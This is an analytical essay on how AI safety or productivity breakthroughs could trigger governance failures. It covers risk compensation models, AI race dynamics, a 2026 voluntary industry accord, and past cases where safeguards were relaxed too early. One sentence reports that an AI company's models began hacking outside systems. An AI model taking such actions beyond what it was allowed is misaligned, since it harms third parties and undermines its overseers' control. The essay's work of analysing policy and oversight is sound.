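# Preparing for unexpectedly good AI outcomes and the governance failures they could trigger

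## What sudden success means and how it could lead to harm

A sudden success is a large improvement in artificial intelligence (AI) safety, output or checking that arrives sooner than institutions had planned for. Even a real improvement can do harm, because the result depends on what companies, governments and courts do next, and they may not have had time to decide. Most writing on AI risk concerns malfunctions, criminal misuse and AI that escapes human control. Less has been written about sudden success.

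*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists problems that would remain even if AI did as its owners told it, among them dictators with obedient machine armies and a scramble for resources in space. The paper rejects the common "all or nothing" view, in which everything depends on one technical problem: making very capable AI do what people want. On that view, humanity loses control for good if developers fail, and if they succeed, they can use the AI to solve everything else.

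### Three kinds of success

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. In *What success looks like*, Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues imagine a breakthrough in which alignment turns out to be much easier than expected. In this scenario, more capable models understand human values better and develop no strong tendency to seek influence, and researchers have tools to read a model's inner workings when something malfunctions. They hope this is true but do not think it is likely.

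*Alignment is not all you need* calls an AI aligned if it tries to do what its creators intend, which is a weaker condition than being good. One reader took the word to mean that an AI shares human values, in which case it would look after people whatever its owners wanted. The essay's author replied that an AI that does what its creators intend could work well for them without being good for the world. Much of the disagreement about whether success can be dangerous comes from writers using these different meanings of alignment.

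The second kind of success is an abrupt rise in output. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January 2026 AI was doing 90% of the computer programming behind the products of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, including the programming of its own AI. This shows that such a company may need little extra human labour to produce much more. It doesn't show that output has risen, since a company could in principle produce no more than before with fewer people writing code.

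The remaining kind of sudden success is much faster verification. Verification means checking that a system, proof, program or party meets a stated requirement, and the specification is that requirement in writing. Checking can take longer than the work it checks. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Referees spent years checking it and were still only about 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to rewrite the proof so that a computer could check every step, which finished in 2014. Verification would become much faster if AI systems could do this work in days instead of a decade. The same applies to software, where a machine-checked proof can establish that a program never does certain forbidden things, provided the specification lists the right ones.

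Any of these outcomes would be sudden if it arrived faster than the affected institutions could respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that larger training runs, better algorithms and improvements added after training together had the same effect as multiplying the computation behind the best models more than thirtyfold a year. That is a doubling every ten or eleven weeks, which is less time than most legislatures need to pass a contested law.

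### Three ways to fail

A safeguard is any test, limit, monitor, audit or delay that lowers the chance or size of harm from an AI system. Safeguards take time and money, so good news about alignment raises the question of which ones are still worth keeping. Developers expect to relax some of them. *Constitutional adapters* (2026), a paper on correcting models while they run, reproduces principles in which Anthropic predicts that the demands of safe behaviour will probably become "less restrictive as alignment and interpretability research matures". Relaxing safeguards is not wrong in itself, but it is a failure if developers do it before anyone has shown that the new alignment method works on the next, more capable system.

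Competition makes the early date tempting. *Alignment is not all you need* warns that a race to deploy could leave a working solution badly implemented, and that a careful developer who slows down may lose the lead to a careless one. One reader objected that a company with a working method has every reason to use it, because a misaligned system would endanger the company too. This seems right about outright neglect but less convincing about cutting corners, since a firm can apply the method faithfully and still drop the monitors that would have caught its mistakes.

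Success can also concentrate wealth or power. Economists call a sudden, very large gain in income or wealth a windfall. They use "rent" for income above what was needed to produce something, usually earned because its source is scarce or controlled by someone. If a barrel of oil costs $20 to extract and sells for $70, about $50 of the price is rent. A firm that alone had an AI able to do most office work could collect far larger rents than any oil company has. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) gives reasons to expect few such firms, because talent, data and computing power are already concentrated among a small number of developers. It also gives reasons for doubt, such as the possibility that skills learned in one industry transfer poorly to another, in which case AI might produce many separate monopolies instead of a global one.

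Speed makes the concentration worse, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use a toy model to show why. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country that starts ahead stays ahead by the same ratio. Suppose instead that growth keeps accelerating, so that an economy's size at time *t* is e^(*t*²), and that one country is one time unit ahead of another. The ratio between them is then e^(2*t*+1), which rises from about 20 at *t* = 1 to about 150 at *t* = 2, even though both follow the same curve. This result assumes accelerating growth, which nobody has observed over the relevant range, but it explains why a lead that would be harmless under slow growth might become harmful when growth speeds up.

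Wealth on that scale becomes a source of power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents a dilemma for the extreme case, in which an AI is strong enough to dominate humanity. If it is misaligned, it might do so, and if it is aligned, it would give whoever commands it a degree of power that plausibly no human can be trusted with. For more ordinary cases, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) usefully points out that concentrated power alone does not establish that a catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why courts, elections, rivals and other means of correction fail to stop it.

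The last failure is that institutions may be overwhelmed, even if no one acts maliciously or carelessly. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that the technology of 1925 to 2025 had arrived on schedule while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In another version, they compress the century into a decade, so the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision forced within a day would have been quite different and much riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that AI advisers might help, but people would still have to read the advice, argue about it and vote.

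### Comparing three worlds

Calling something a harm of success means comparing it with an alternative, and it is easy to get the comparison wrong. If AI makes a few people in a country enormously rich and everybody else slightly better off, the result looks bad compared with the same country with the wealth widely shared, but it may look fine compared with the same country without an AI boom. A fair test therefore needs three scenarios: no success, success that institutions handle well, and success that they handle badly.

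A badly handled success is a net loss if it leaves the world worse off than no success would have, and a forgone gain if it leaves the world better off, but less so than good handling would have. As a hypothetical example, suppose an alignment method cuts each deployed AI system's chance of a serious accident from 1% to 0.1%, and companies respond by deploying more systems.

| World | Systems in use | Chance of accident in each | Expected accidents |
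|---|---|---|---|
| No success | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Success, handled well | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Success, handled badly: forgone gain | 500 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Success, handled badly: net loss | 2,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

The breakthrough is equally real in the last three rows. What decides between them is how far people's behaviour changes in response.

The table counts only accidents, but 2,000 systems presumably do more useful work than 100, perhaps enough to justify the extra accident. Some progress would also have come without the sudden success, so the present is not the right baseline. And a country may gain overall while its translators or its poorest region end up worse off than if nothing had happened. Anyone who claims a net loss therefore has to specify what they are counting, over what period and for whom. Many warnings about AI windfalls don't specify this, and on inspection they describe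 forgone gains rather than net losses.

The distinction matters because the two cases call for opposite remedies. When a success threatens to leave people worse off than they would have been without it, there is a case for restraint. Regulators can keep the old safeguards in force, or developers can withhold a new capability until they can show that the conditions for safe use are in place. At worst, people go without the success, which in this case is the better outcome.

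Slowing down does damage when the harm is a forgone gain, meaning that a success does less good than it could have, because even a mishandled success is helping. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a key American meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine. It took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. The country was still better off with the vaccine than without it, so the remedy was a faster procedure, and more delay would have added to the loss. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as inventions that worked technically but did less good than they could have because of regulation or misplaced fears. He is clearly describing forgone gains, though it is debatable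 whether the fears were misplaced in each case.

### Where the idea came from

People worried about who would benefit from AI before the current systems existed. In *Superintelligence*, a book on AI that far exceeds human abilities, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) proposed the common good principle. Under this principle, developers should build superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity", and it should serve "widely shared ethical ideals".

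Bostrom wanted the norm adopted early because, while no one knows which project will succeed first, each has a selfish reason to favour sharing, since it may lose. Once the leading project knows it is likely to win, the appeal to self-interest stops working. But in 2014 Bostrom thought a formal worldwide project was premature and might even speed up the technology, so he settled for a moral norm that others could later turn into verifiable requirements. Firms could put the norm into practice through a windfall clause, an advance promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold.

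Others also favored committing early. In the Future of Life Institute's *Shared Benefit Principle* (2018), the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene described the principle as declaring, before anyone knows who will hold the technology, that it is not a private good. O'Keefe, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, presented the windfall clause in 2019 as a way of serving Bostrom's principle, and the full proposal followed a year later. A participant in *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group on the book, had already objected that everyone will support the principle beforehand and whoever gains the advantage will then decline to share. Bostrom's argument for why people would sign early does not explain why they would later pay.

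Safety researchers' stories about success tended to stop at the technical solution. Hobbhahn and colleagues sketched six ways in which very powerful AI could go well. A commenter pointed out that nobody seemed to know what a lab should do on the day it succeeded at alignment, and was nervous about leaving the question to the AI. Hobbhahn and colleagues agreed that the criticism was fair and said they had left such matters out for length. Some later writing focuses on society instead. *What Success Might Look Like* sets the technical problem aside and describes a society in which people remain in charge of their companies and their AI.

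*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2026) repeats the complaint, asserting that AI companies are mostly ignoring the problems that would follow alignment, with Anthropic making a weak effort on a few of them. One reader replied that human-level AI could solve any problem humans can, so there is little to fear from waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse have the stronger argument, at least for agreements about power. Some problems will arrive before any AI capable of solving them. Others can be solved only while nobody knows who will win, and even a more intelligent AI could not restore that uncertainty later.

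### Why not attend only to disasters?

A sceptic could accept all this and still think that preparing for success distracts from reducing risk. Amodei explains that he talks mostly about risks because the basic technology and many of its benefits seem inevitable, while the risks depend on what people do. Bostrom proposes a more general rule of thumb, Maxipok, that people who want to do the most good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids extinction or some equally permanent ruin.

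MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, answer with a piece of bookkeeping. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding such a catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the world if it is avoided, with the subscript *b* for doing nothing special and *x* for some action. The action's total effect is then

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

The left-hand term is the value of a safer world, and the right-hand term is the value of a better one. In the paper's example, a world government cuts the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero but makes all later life 5% worse through authoritarian control. With *K*_b set at 1, the gain in safety is 0.01 and the loss in quality is 0.05, for a total of −0.04. Under Maxipok, the government is still the right choice, but by the three-world test, its complete success in safety causes a net loss.

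MacAskill also illustrates the forgone gains with figures, given in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that a surviving world achieves 10% of what it could. Making survival certain would add 2 percentage points of the best possible value, while making the surviving world as good as it could be would add 72. These numbers are assumptions, and MacAskill concedes that it is far less clear how to achieve the larger improvement.

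The arithmetic depends on whether forgone gains are lost permanently, which is disputed. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would drift towards the best one over time, in which case a badly handled success would eventually correct itself and only ruin would be worth worrying about. MacAskill and Assadi reply that a dictator secure in power might learn what is good and not care, and that decisions about power made this century could become permanent. Their reply casts doubt on Bostrom's suggestion but does not show that such permanence is likely.

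Governments can act before settling that question, because the same institutions deal with both good and bad news. A regulator with the staff to judge whether a model is dangerous can also judge whether a limit is still needed. The passage of Anthropic's principles reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* groups an AI takeover with an illegitimate seizure of power by people, including Anthropic's own employees, and much the same oversight would have to catch either. The overlap is only partial, though. Wide access to powerful AI makes it harder for one group to dominate, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that it also raises the question of whether anyone can monitor what so many users do with it.

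## How a safety breakthrough can lead developers to take more risk

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers had largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risk because an activity has become safer. The companies in the hypothetical example above did this when they responded to a better alignment method by deploying up to twenty times as many systems.

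Researchers disagree about how common this effect is. Sobel and Nesbit in 2007, and Pope and Tollison in 2010, found especially strong evidence of it in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Many studies of other activities, including some that followed up on Peltzman's, found little or none. This may be partly because drivers can take a long time to notice that cars have become safer, and speed limits also take time to change, so a study soon after a new safety rule could miss the response. Racing drivers also have more to gain from speeding up, since going slightly faster may win them the race, while a commuter who speeds saves only a few minutes. AI companies competing to release the best model look more like the racers.

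Something similar may already have happened in AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like the ones rated highly. This made models more reliable, and it may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. It's hard to be sure, because we don't know what they would have released without it.

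### A developer with no rivals

Risk compensation can be severe even without competition. The economist Philip Trammell showed this with a model of a single developer. Outsiders do an amount of safety work *S*, and the developer then chooses how capable a system to build, *C*. Setting *C* = 0 means building the most capable system that carries no risk of catastrophe, so it doesn't mean doing without AI. Above that level, the chance that humanity survives is

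*P* = e^(−*C*/*S*).

More capability lowers this chance and more safety work raises it. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer. Survival is worth *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of a world with nothing beyond the riskless system. The developer's expected payoff is therefore

e^(−*C*/*S*)(*C* + *k*).

To find the best choice, differentiate with respect to *C* and set the result to zero:

e^(−*C*/*S*)[1 − (*C* + *k*)/*S*] = 0, which gives *C* = *S* − *k*.

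If *S* is less than *k*, the developer stays at *C* = 0. Otherwise the chance of survival is e^(−(1 − *k*/*S*)). If the developer thinks a world without the risky system is better than a catastrophe, *k* is positive and this chance falls as *S* rises, so more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely.

This is less surprising given that safety work lets the developer increase capability without increasing risk. When *S* doubles, the developer can double *C* and keep the same chance of survival. With *k* = 0 it does that, so survival stays at e^(−1), about 37%, however much safety work anyone does. With a positive *k* it more than doubles *C*, so the chance of survival falls.

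The benefits of capability presumably run out at some point, which changes the result. Suppose that *k* = 1 and that the developer gains nothing beyond *C* = 3. The final column below adds to Trammell's model a bystander who would die in the same catastrophe but gains only a quarter as much as the developer from each unit of capability.

| Safety work *S* | Capability chosen *C* | Chance of survival | Developer's expected payoff | Bystander's expected payoff |
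|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.89 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 3 (the maximum) | 0.69 | 2.75 | 1.20 |

Aviation probably followed this path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early improvements made flying common, and later ones made each flight much safer. Passengers gain little from reckless flying, so airlines had no reason to respond to the later improvements by taking more risk.

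The developer in the table never loses from a breakthrough, because it could always leave *C* where it was and get the same benefits at lower risk. If it chooses a higher *C* instead, it must expect to do better still. The developer therefore accepts the fall in survival from 1 to 0.47 in exchange for greater benefits, but the lives at risk include other people's. For the bystander, a breakthrough that raises *S* from 1 to 2 or 4 is a net loss, and only the jump to 8 is an improvement. Risk compensation in this model would not be a concern if everyone shared the gains as fully as the risks and developers judged the risks correctly. Sharing profits would bring the developer's interests closer to the bystander's, though firms need a reason to do it.

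Misjudging a breakthrough can hurt the developer too. Suppose *S* is 2 but the developer believes it is 4. It sets *C* = 3, and the true chance of survival is e^(−1.5), or 0.223. Its expected payoff is 0.223 × 4 = 0.89, which is less than the 1 it would have had by building nothing risky and the 1.21 it could have expected had it known the true value of *S*. Such mistakes seem most likely with new methods, which nobody has yet seen fail, and it is hard to tell whether a breakthrough is real.

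A limit on capability would prevent developers from responding to a safety breakthrough by taking more risk. If safety (*S*) rises to 4 while a regulator holds capability (*C*) at 1, the chance of survival is 0.78, compared with 0.47 without the limit. But the same limit would be too strict at *S* = 8, where even the bystander would be better off with *C* = 3.

Trammell doesn't claim to know how large the effect is for AI. In the model, safety work backfires when two conditions hold: the developer would rather go without the risky system than suffer a catastrophe, and fear of catastrophe is keeping *C* far below the level the developer would otherwise choose. Trammell thinks the second condition often fails and that compensation is therefore usually partial. Developers also take time to respond, and the world is safer until they do. Safety methods that protect only the mid-sized systems a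 company already planned to release give it less reason to build bigger ones than methods that work at every size.

### When rivals use up the breakthrough

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how the value of finishing first in an AI race can weaken a developer's incentive to be careful. Researchers have since studied what happens when safety becomes easier to achieve during such a race.

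The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* starts with a hypothetical case in which safety researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and explain it to every relevant company and government, yet several years later the systems in use are just as risky as before. The app runs a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, in which companies trade safety against performance. Each level of safety limits how much performance a company can reach, and a breakthrough raises that limit. A company could then keep its performance the same and be safer, or it could accept as much risk as before, or more, and build a better system than its rivals have.

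A simple example, cruder than their model, shows how rivalry can use up the whole improvement. Two firms choose performance levels *p*₁ and *p*₂. The winner takes a prize worth 1, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. A disaster caused by either firm wipes out the prize, and the chance of avoiding one is e^(−(*p*₁ + *p*₂)/*S*). The first firm therefore maximises

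e^(−(*p*₁ + *p*₂)/*S*) × *p*₁/(*p*₁ + *p*₂),

and the other firm does the same for *p*₂. Each settles on a performance of *S*/2, so the chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−1), or 37%, whatever the value of *S*. When *S* doubles, both firms double their performance and neither gains any ground on the other. If each could trust the other to stay close to zero, they would have the same odds of winning the same prize at almost no risk.

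This changes when firms reach what Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, calls a performance boundary. Beyond this level, further performance is prohibitively expensive. Suppose neither firm in the example can raise its performance above 1. Raising *S* from 1 to 2 still doesn't change the chance of avoiding disaster, because both firms respond by increasing performance from 0.5 to 1. At *S* = 4 they can't increase it any further, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 61%. At *S* = 8 it is 78%.

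For the same reason, Modeling Cooperation concludes that large improvements help more reliably than small ones, at least where companies are holding back out of caution. Careless companies are already at the boundary, so even a small improvement makes them safer. But safety research might also make higher performance easier to achieve and so move the boundary outwards. Companies would then again offset some of the safety gain by taking more risk, though probably less than when they are far from the boundary.

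Modeling Cooperation finds that a safety breakthrough can make a race more dangerous in its model, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the contest has a particular mathematical form. It considers this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". This is compatible with Trammell's result because the two start from different levels of risk. Most of the damage in Trammell's example comes when *S* rises from 1 to 2 and the developer goes from taking no risk to taking some, whereas companies in a race are usually taking risks already. A net loss is therefore most plausible for a system so dangerous that nobody would have built it without the breakthrough.

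*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) finds a similar pattern when computing power becomes cheaper. In its model, developers divide computing power between safety and performance. *α* and *β* measure how well safety and performance, respectively, scale with computing power, and *θ* measures how quickly safety gets harder as performance rises. For two identical developers, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. If safety and performance scale equally well, this happens whenever *θ* is above 1.

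A small subsidy to one developer can make the world less safe, because the developer uses it to compete harder. A very large one pushes the chance of a safe outcome towards certainty, because rivals can no longer keep up and the favoured developer can be careful without losing the race. This result depends on the prize not growing with performance. A subsidy that large also hands the race to one company, which brings the dangers of concentrated power.

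### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

These models show the direction of the effect but give little indication of its size. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate it for the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies each spend half of their computing power on capability research and get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule instead sets the same research share for every company, at the level that is best for them jointly, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%.

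The difference comes from what each company counts when it considers a month's delay. Delay gives safety research more time, and a company accepts another month only if this lowers the total hazard by enough. In a race, the required reduction is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

*N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, *π* is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's total value, and *κ* measures how much arriving early improves a company's odds of winning. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, *π* = 0.5 and *κ* = 0.075, the sum is about 8.3% a month. Under the common rule, it is only 0.25%. All the companies then arrive together, so none gains an advantage by hurrying, and they weigh the whole danger instead of a third of it.

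Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The 18-month race is therefore an assumption, and the 69 months follows from it. The slow path is extreme, because it leaves only 0.06% of computing power for capability research. If the rule may delay the endpoint by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47%. If the risk starts at 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller absolute reduction. Slowing down helps only because companies keep learning about safety in the meantime. The model leaves out foreign rivals.

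Gan also tests the effect of more productive safety research, the model's closest equivalent to a breakthrough. If safety research yields a quarter more knowledge and companies don't change their speed, the risk falls from 75% to 63%. But the companies respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain. Even companies under the common rule speed up a little. Because this compensation is only partial, the race causes a forgone gain rather than a net loss under the three-world test.

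### What the White House Accord leaves out

In September 2026 the heads of six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, went to the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it fits on one page and that President Trump called it "morally binding". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promises four layers of protection:

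- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are
- an internal team to make sure that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the results

The text allows that governments might later turn these steps into law, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and does not mention speed. In the model, it doesn't slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from arriving early. The audits could still make companies put more effort into safety, but the race limits how much that achieves. If every company raised the safety share of its computing power from 5% to 25% while still racing, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety effort under a common rule. A voluntary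 promise to slow down would not do much better unless everyone kept it. If one company cut its research to the coordinated level, the others would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%.

The model doesn't cover how well the audits would work, and they may be more useful than these figures suggest. An independent auditor could correct the kind of mistake Trammell's developer made. If the auditor convinced the developer that *S* was 2 and not 4, the chance of survival would rise from 0.22 to 0.61. But an audit can't give the developer a reason to care about the bystander. The accord also doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so the people who bear the risk may never see them.

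Gan finds one other way to slow the race, which is for every company to publish its capability research immediately. Hurrying would then give no company a lead over its rivals. This is more of a thought experiment than a policy, because real companies publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign competitors would read whatever they published.

### How people behave in a laboratory race

All of these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in practice by pairing online participants, each representing a technology company, and analysing the choices of 338 people.

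In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player one step forward and an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

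A player who won or tied the race could still suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk. Fernández Domingos and Han set this maximum at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. If people compensate for risk, they should choose Unsafe more often when the maximum is lower.

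Players chose Unsafe only slightly more often at 10% (64% of the time) than at 60% or 90% (56% at both). The researchers had registered the comparison between 60% and 90% in advance, and it showed no difference. A player's general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict how they played.

Multiplying each maximum by the average share of Unsafe choices gives a rough setback risk of 51%, 33% and 6% for a typical player who won. If players facing the 10% maximum had chosen Unsafe only 56% of the time, their risk would have been 5.6% instead of 6.4%. So the extra risk-taking offset less than one percentage point of a very large improvement in safety. Even that may be an overestimate, because the researchers added the 10% group later, and about 70% of it came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once they controlled for such differences, the effect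 of the maximum risk was no longer statistically significant.

The rival's behaviour seemed to matter more. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. If companies behave the same way, a single developer that relaxes after a breakthrough could lead the others to relax too. But Fernández Domingos and Han found this pattern in exploratory analyses after their main predictions had failed. With the type of regression they had preregistered, the effect was smaller and just short of statistical significance.

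The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often if both sides had just played Safe, but this result was significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's opening move. The pattern disappeared after a player's own Unsafe choice. Every pair also competed under the same rules, so the experiment can't show whether competition made people less careful. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game had no counterpart to the bystander, who has the most to fear from risk compensation in Trammell's model.

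### Are developers holding back at all?

A safety breakthrough can lead developers to take more risk only if concern about risk was holding them back. If they are already building as fast as they can, the breakthrough simply lowers the risk. One critic of Trammell's model made this objection, and Trammell largely accepted it as a description of the present. There is some evidence for it. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the White House signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A company that ignores warnings will probably not change its plans much because of reassurance.

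But slowing down is only one form of restraint. A company can train models as fast as possible and still delay a release, limit who may use a model or keep people in charge of important decisions. A convincing alignment method would weaken the case for all of these precautions. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that a breakthrough would speed up research than against the claim that it would lead companies to relax these precautions.

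Trammell also expects restraint to grow. Current systems offer limited benefits at limited risk, so fear of catastrophe holds developers back only a little. They would hesitate much more over a system that offered enormous benefits but carried a serious chance of disaster, and a safety breakthrough would then have more restraint to remove. The critic replied that this period of restraint may never come, because companies might race at full speed until something goes badly wrong. If it does come, the critic thought, the greatest danger would be the developer who sees the least risk and presses ahead alone. Much technical safety research would then also help by giving everyone a similar picture of the danger.

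Good regulation would itself make risk compensation possible. The more that rules and audits keep companies from building or selling what they otherwise could, the more those companies would gain from a safety breakthrough, and the harder they would push to have the limits lifted.

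## When safeguards can be relaxed after a breakthrough

Companies that ask regulators to lift limits after a safety breakthrough will sometimes be right. A precaution that made sense for a dangerous system is unnecessary for a safe one, and someone has to judge when the evidence is good enough to drop it. AI developers have made few such judgments so far, but doctors and engineers have made many, often just after a great success.

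### Malaria after the spraying stopped

In the mid-twentieth century, health workers reduced malaria in many countries by spraying the inside of houses with insecticides such as DDT, but the disease often returned. In *Malaria resurgence* (2012), Cohen, Smith and colleagues searched the medical literature and found 75 resurgences in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s. Published accounts attributed 68 of them (91%) at least partly to weakened control programmes, and only 24 to insecticide or drug resistance.

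Epidemiologists describe a place's potential for malaria by its basic reproduction number, the average number of new infections that one infection causes when nobody is immune and nothing is done to control the disease. Suppose the number is 3 and spraying prevents 80% of transmission. Each infection then causes only 0.6 others, and the disease dwindles. But the basic reproduction number is still 3, so if the spraying stops, a few leftover or imported cases are enough to start the growth again. A very low case count therefore shows that the spraying works but doesn't show that it is no longer needed.

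Sri Lanka had 2.8 million malaria cases in 1946 and 17 in 1963, 11 of them imported. It stopped spraying in 1964, when its surveillance was weak and many people were moving for mining and farm work. In 1969 it had 538,000 cases. In Thailand, donors phased out their help in 1970, after the share of blood tests showing malaria had fallen to 1.7%. Within six years the share was back up to 8%. Cohen and colleagues call this a paradox of success, because the better a programme works, the less people see of the disease and the easier it is to cut the budget.

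The 91% includes resurgences that success did not bring on, though. Money ran out in 37 cases, often because a donor had only promised a few years of it, and war or disaster disrupted 17 programmes. Another 17 were stopped on purpose, many of them pilot projects with a planned end. Complacency or poor execution was reported in 32 cases, and the categories overlap. The evidence is also thin, since only 45 of the 273 causal claims came with any in-depth analysis, although 27 of those 45 still attributed resurgence to weakened programmes. And a review of resurgences leaves out the countries where malaria did not resurge. Only four of the 50 programmes that had eliminated malaria appear in it.

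By the three-world test, Sri Lanka's resurgence was a forgone gain, because even in 1969 the country had far fewer cases than in 1946. Temporary protection against malaria can also produce a net loss, since people don't build up immunity while they are protected. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* (Greenwood, Zongo and colleagues, 2022) describes a Tanzanian trial that gave infants preventive drugs for a year. By the age of four, these children had suffered slightly more mild episodes in total than children who never got the drugs, though fewer severe ones. In three other studies, which gave drugs seasonally, the cases prevented far outnumbered the extra cases afterwards.

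### Tuberculosis in New York

Tuberculosis funding in the United States shrank along with the disease, and the federal government ended its dedicated funding in 1972, according to *Treatment of Active Tuberculosis in Chicago, 2008-2011*. Between 1978 and 1992, the number of tuberculosis patients in New York City nearly tripled. *Essential Components of a Public Health Tuberculosis Prevention, Control, and Elimination Program* lists HIV, immigration from countries where tuberculosis was common, and spread inside hospitals, shelters and jails as causes alongside the budget cuts, so some of the rise would have happened even with the old budget.

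The cuts did leave the city badly placed to respond. *Could a tuberculosis epidemic occur in London* (Hayward and Coker, 2000) reports that 40% of the city's tuberculosis patients didn't finish their treatment in 1989. Early in the epidemic, the city had no routine figures on this or on drug resistance, so it was slow to see what was happening. It recognised the need for action in 1987 but had no clear plan in operation until 1992. By 1995 the epidemic had cost more than $1 billion.

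By then the disease was also harder to treat. In the early 1990s, 19% of patients with confirmed tuberculosis had a strain that resisted several drugs. *Tuberculosis in New York City* (Frieden, Fujiwara and colleagues, 1995) credits the recovery mainly to health workers who watched patients take their medicine. Enrolment in that scheme rose from fewer than 100 patients to nearly 1,300, and reported cases fell by 21% in two years. So the city could restore control, but doing so took years, and the disease was more drug-resistant than when the city had stopped worrying about it.

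### NASA's cheaper spacecraft

In 1992 NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, began a policy of building smaller, cheaper spacecraft more often, under the slogan "Faster, Better, Cheaper". Nine of the first ten missions succeeded, according to *Faster, Better, Cheaper Revisited* (Ward, 2010). One of them, Mars Pathfinder, cost a fifteenth as much as the Viking mission to Mars twenty years earlier. But in 1999, four out of five missions failed.

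The policy had changed oversight as well as spending. NASA had replaced close oversight of contractors with what it called "insight" and assigned far fewer people to the job, according to its *Report on Project Management in NASA* (2000). Later projects had to do more with less. A Mars orbiter and lander, developed as one project, together cost about $190 million, slightly less than Pathfinder alone, for about three times as much science. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) judged the project underfunded by at least 30%.

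Both spacecraft were lost. A contractor had given the orbiter's navigators data in English units when they expected metric ones. The mistake caused oddities during the flight to Mars, but nobody investigated them far enough to find the cause. The lander probably shut off its engines too early because its legs sent a false touchdown signal as they unfolded. A ground test should have exposed this fault, but engineers had wired the sensors incorrectly and never repeated the test with the right wiring. The lander couldn't send data during its descent, so this explanation remains a best guess.

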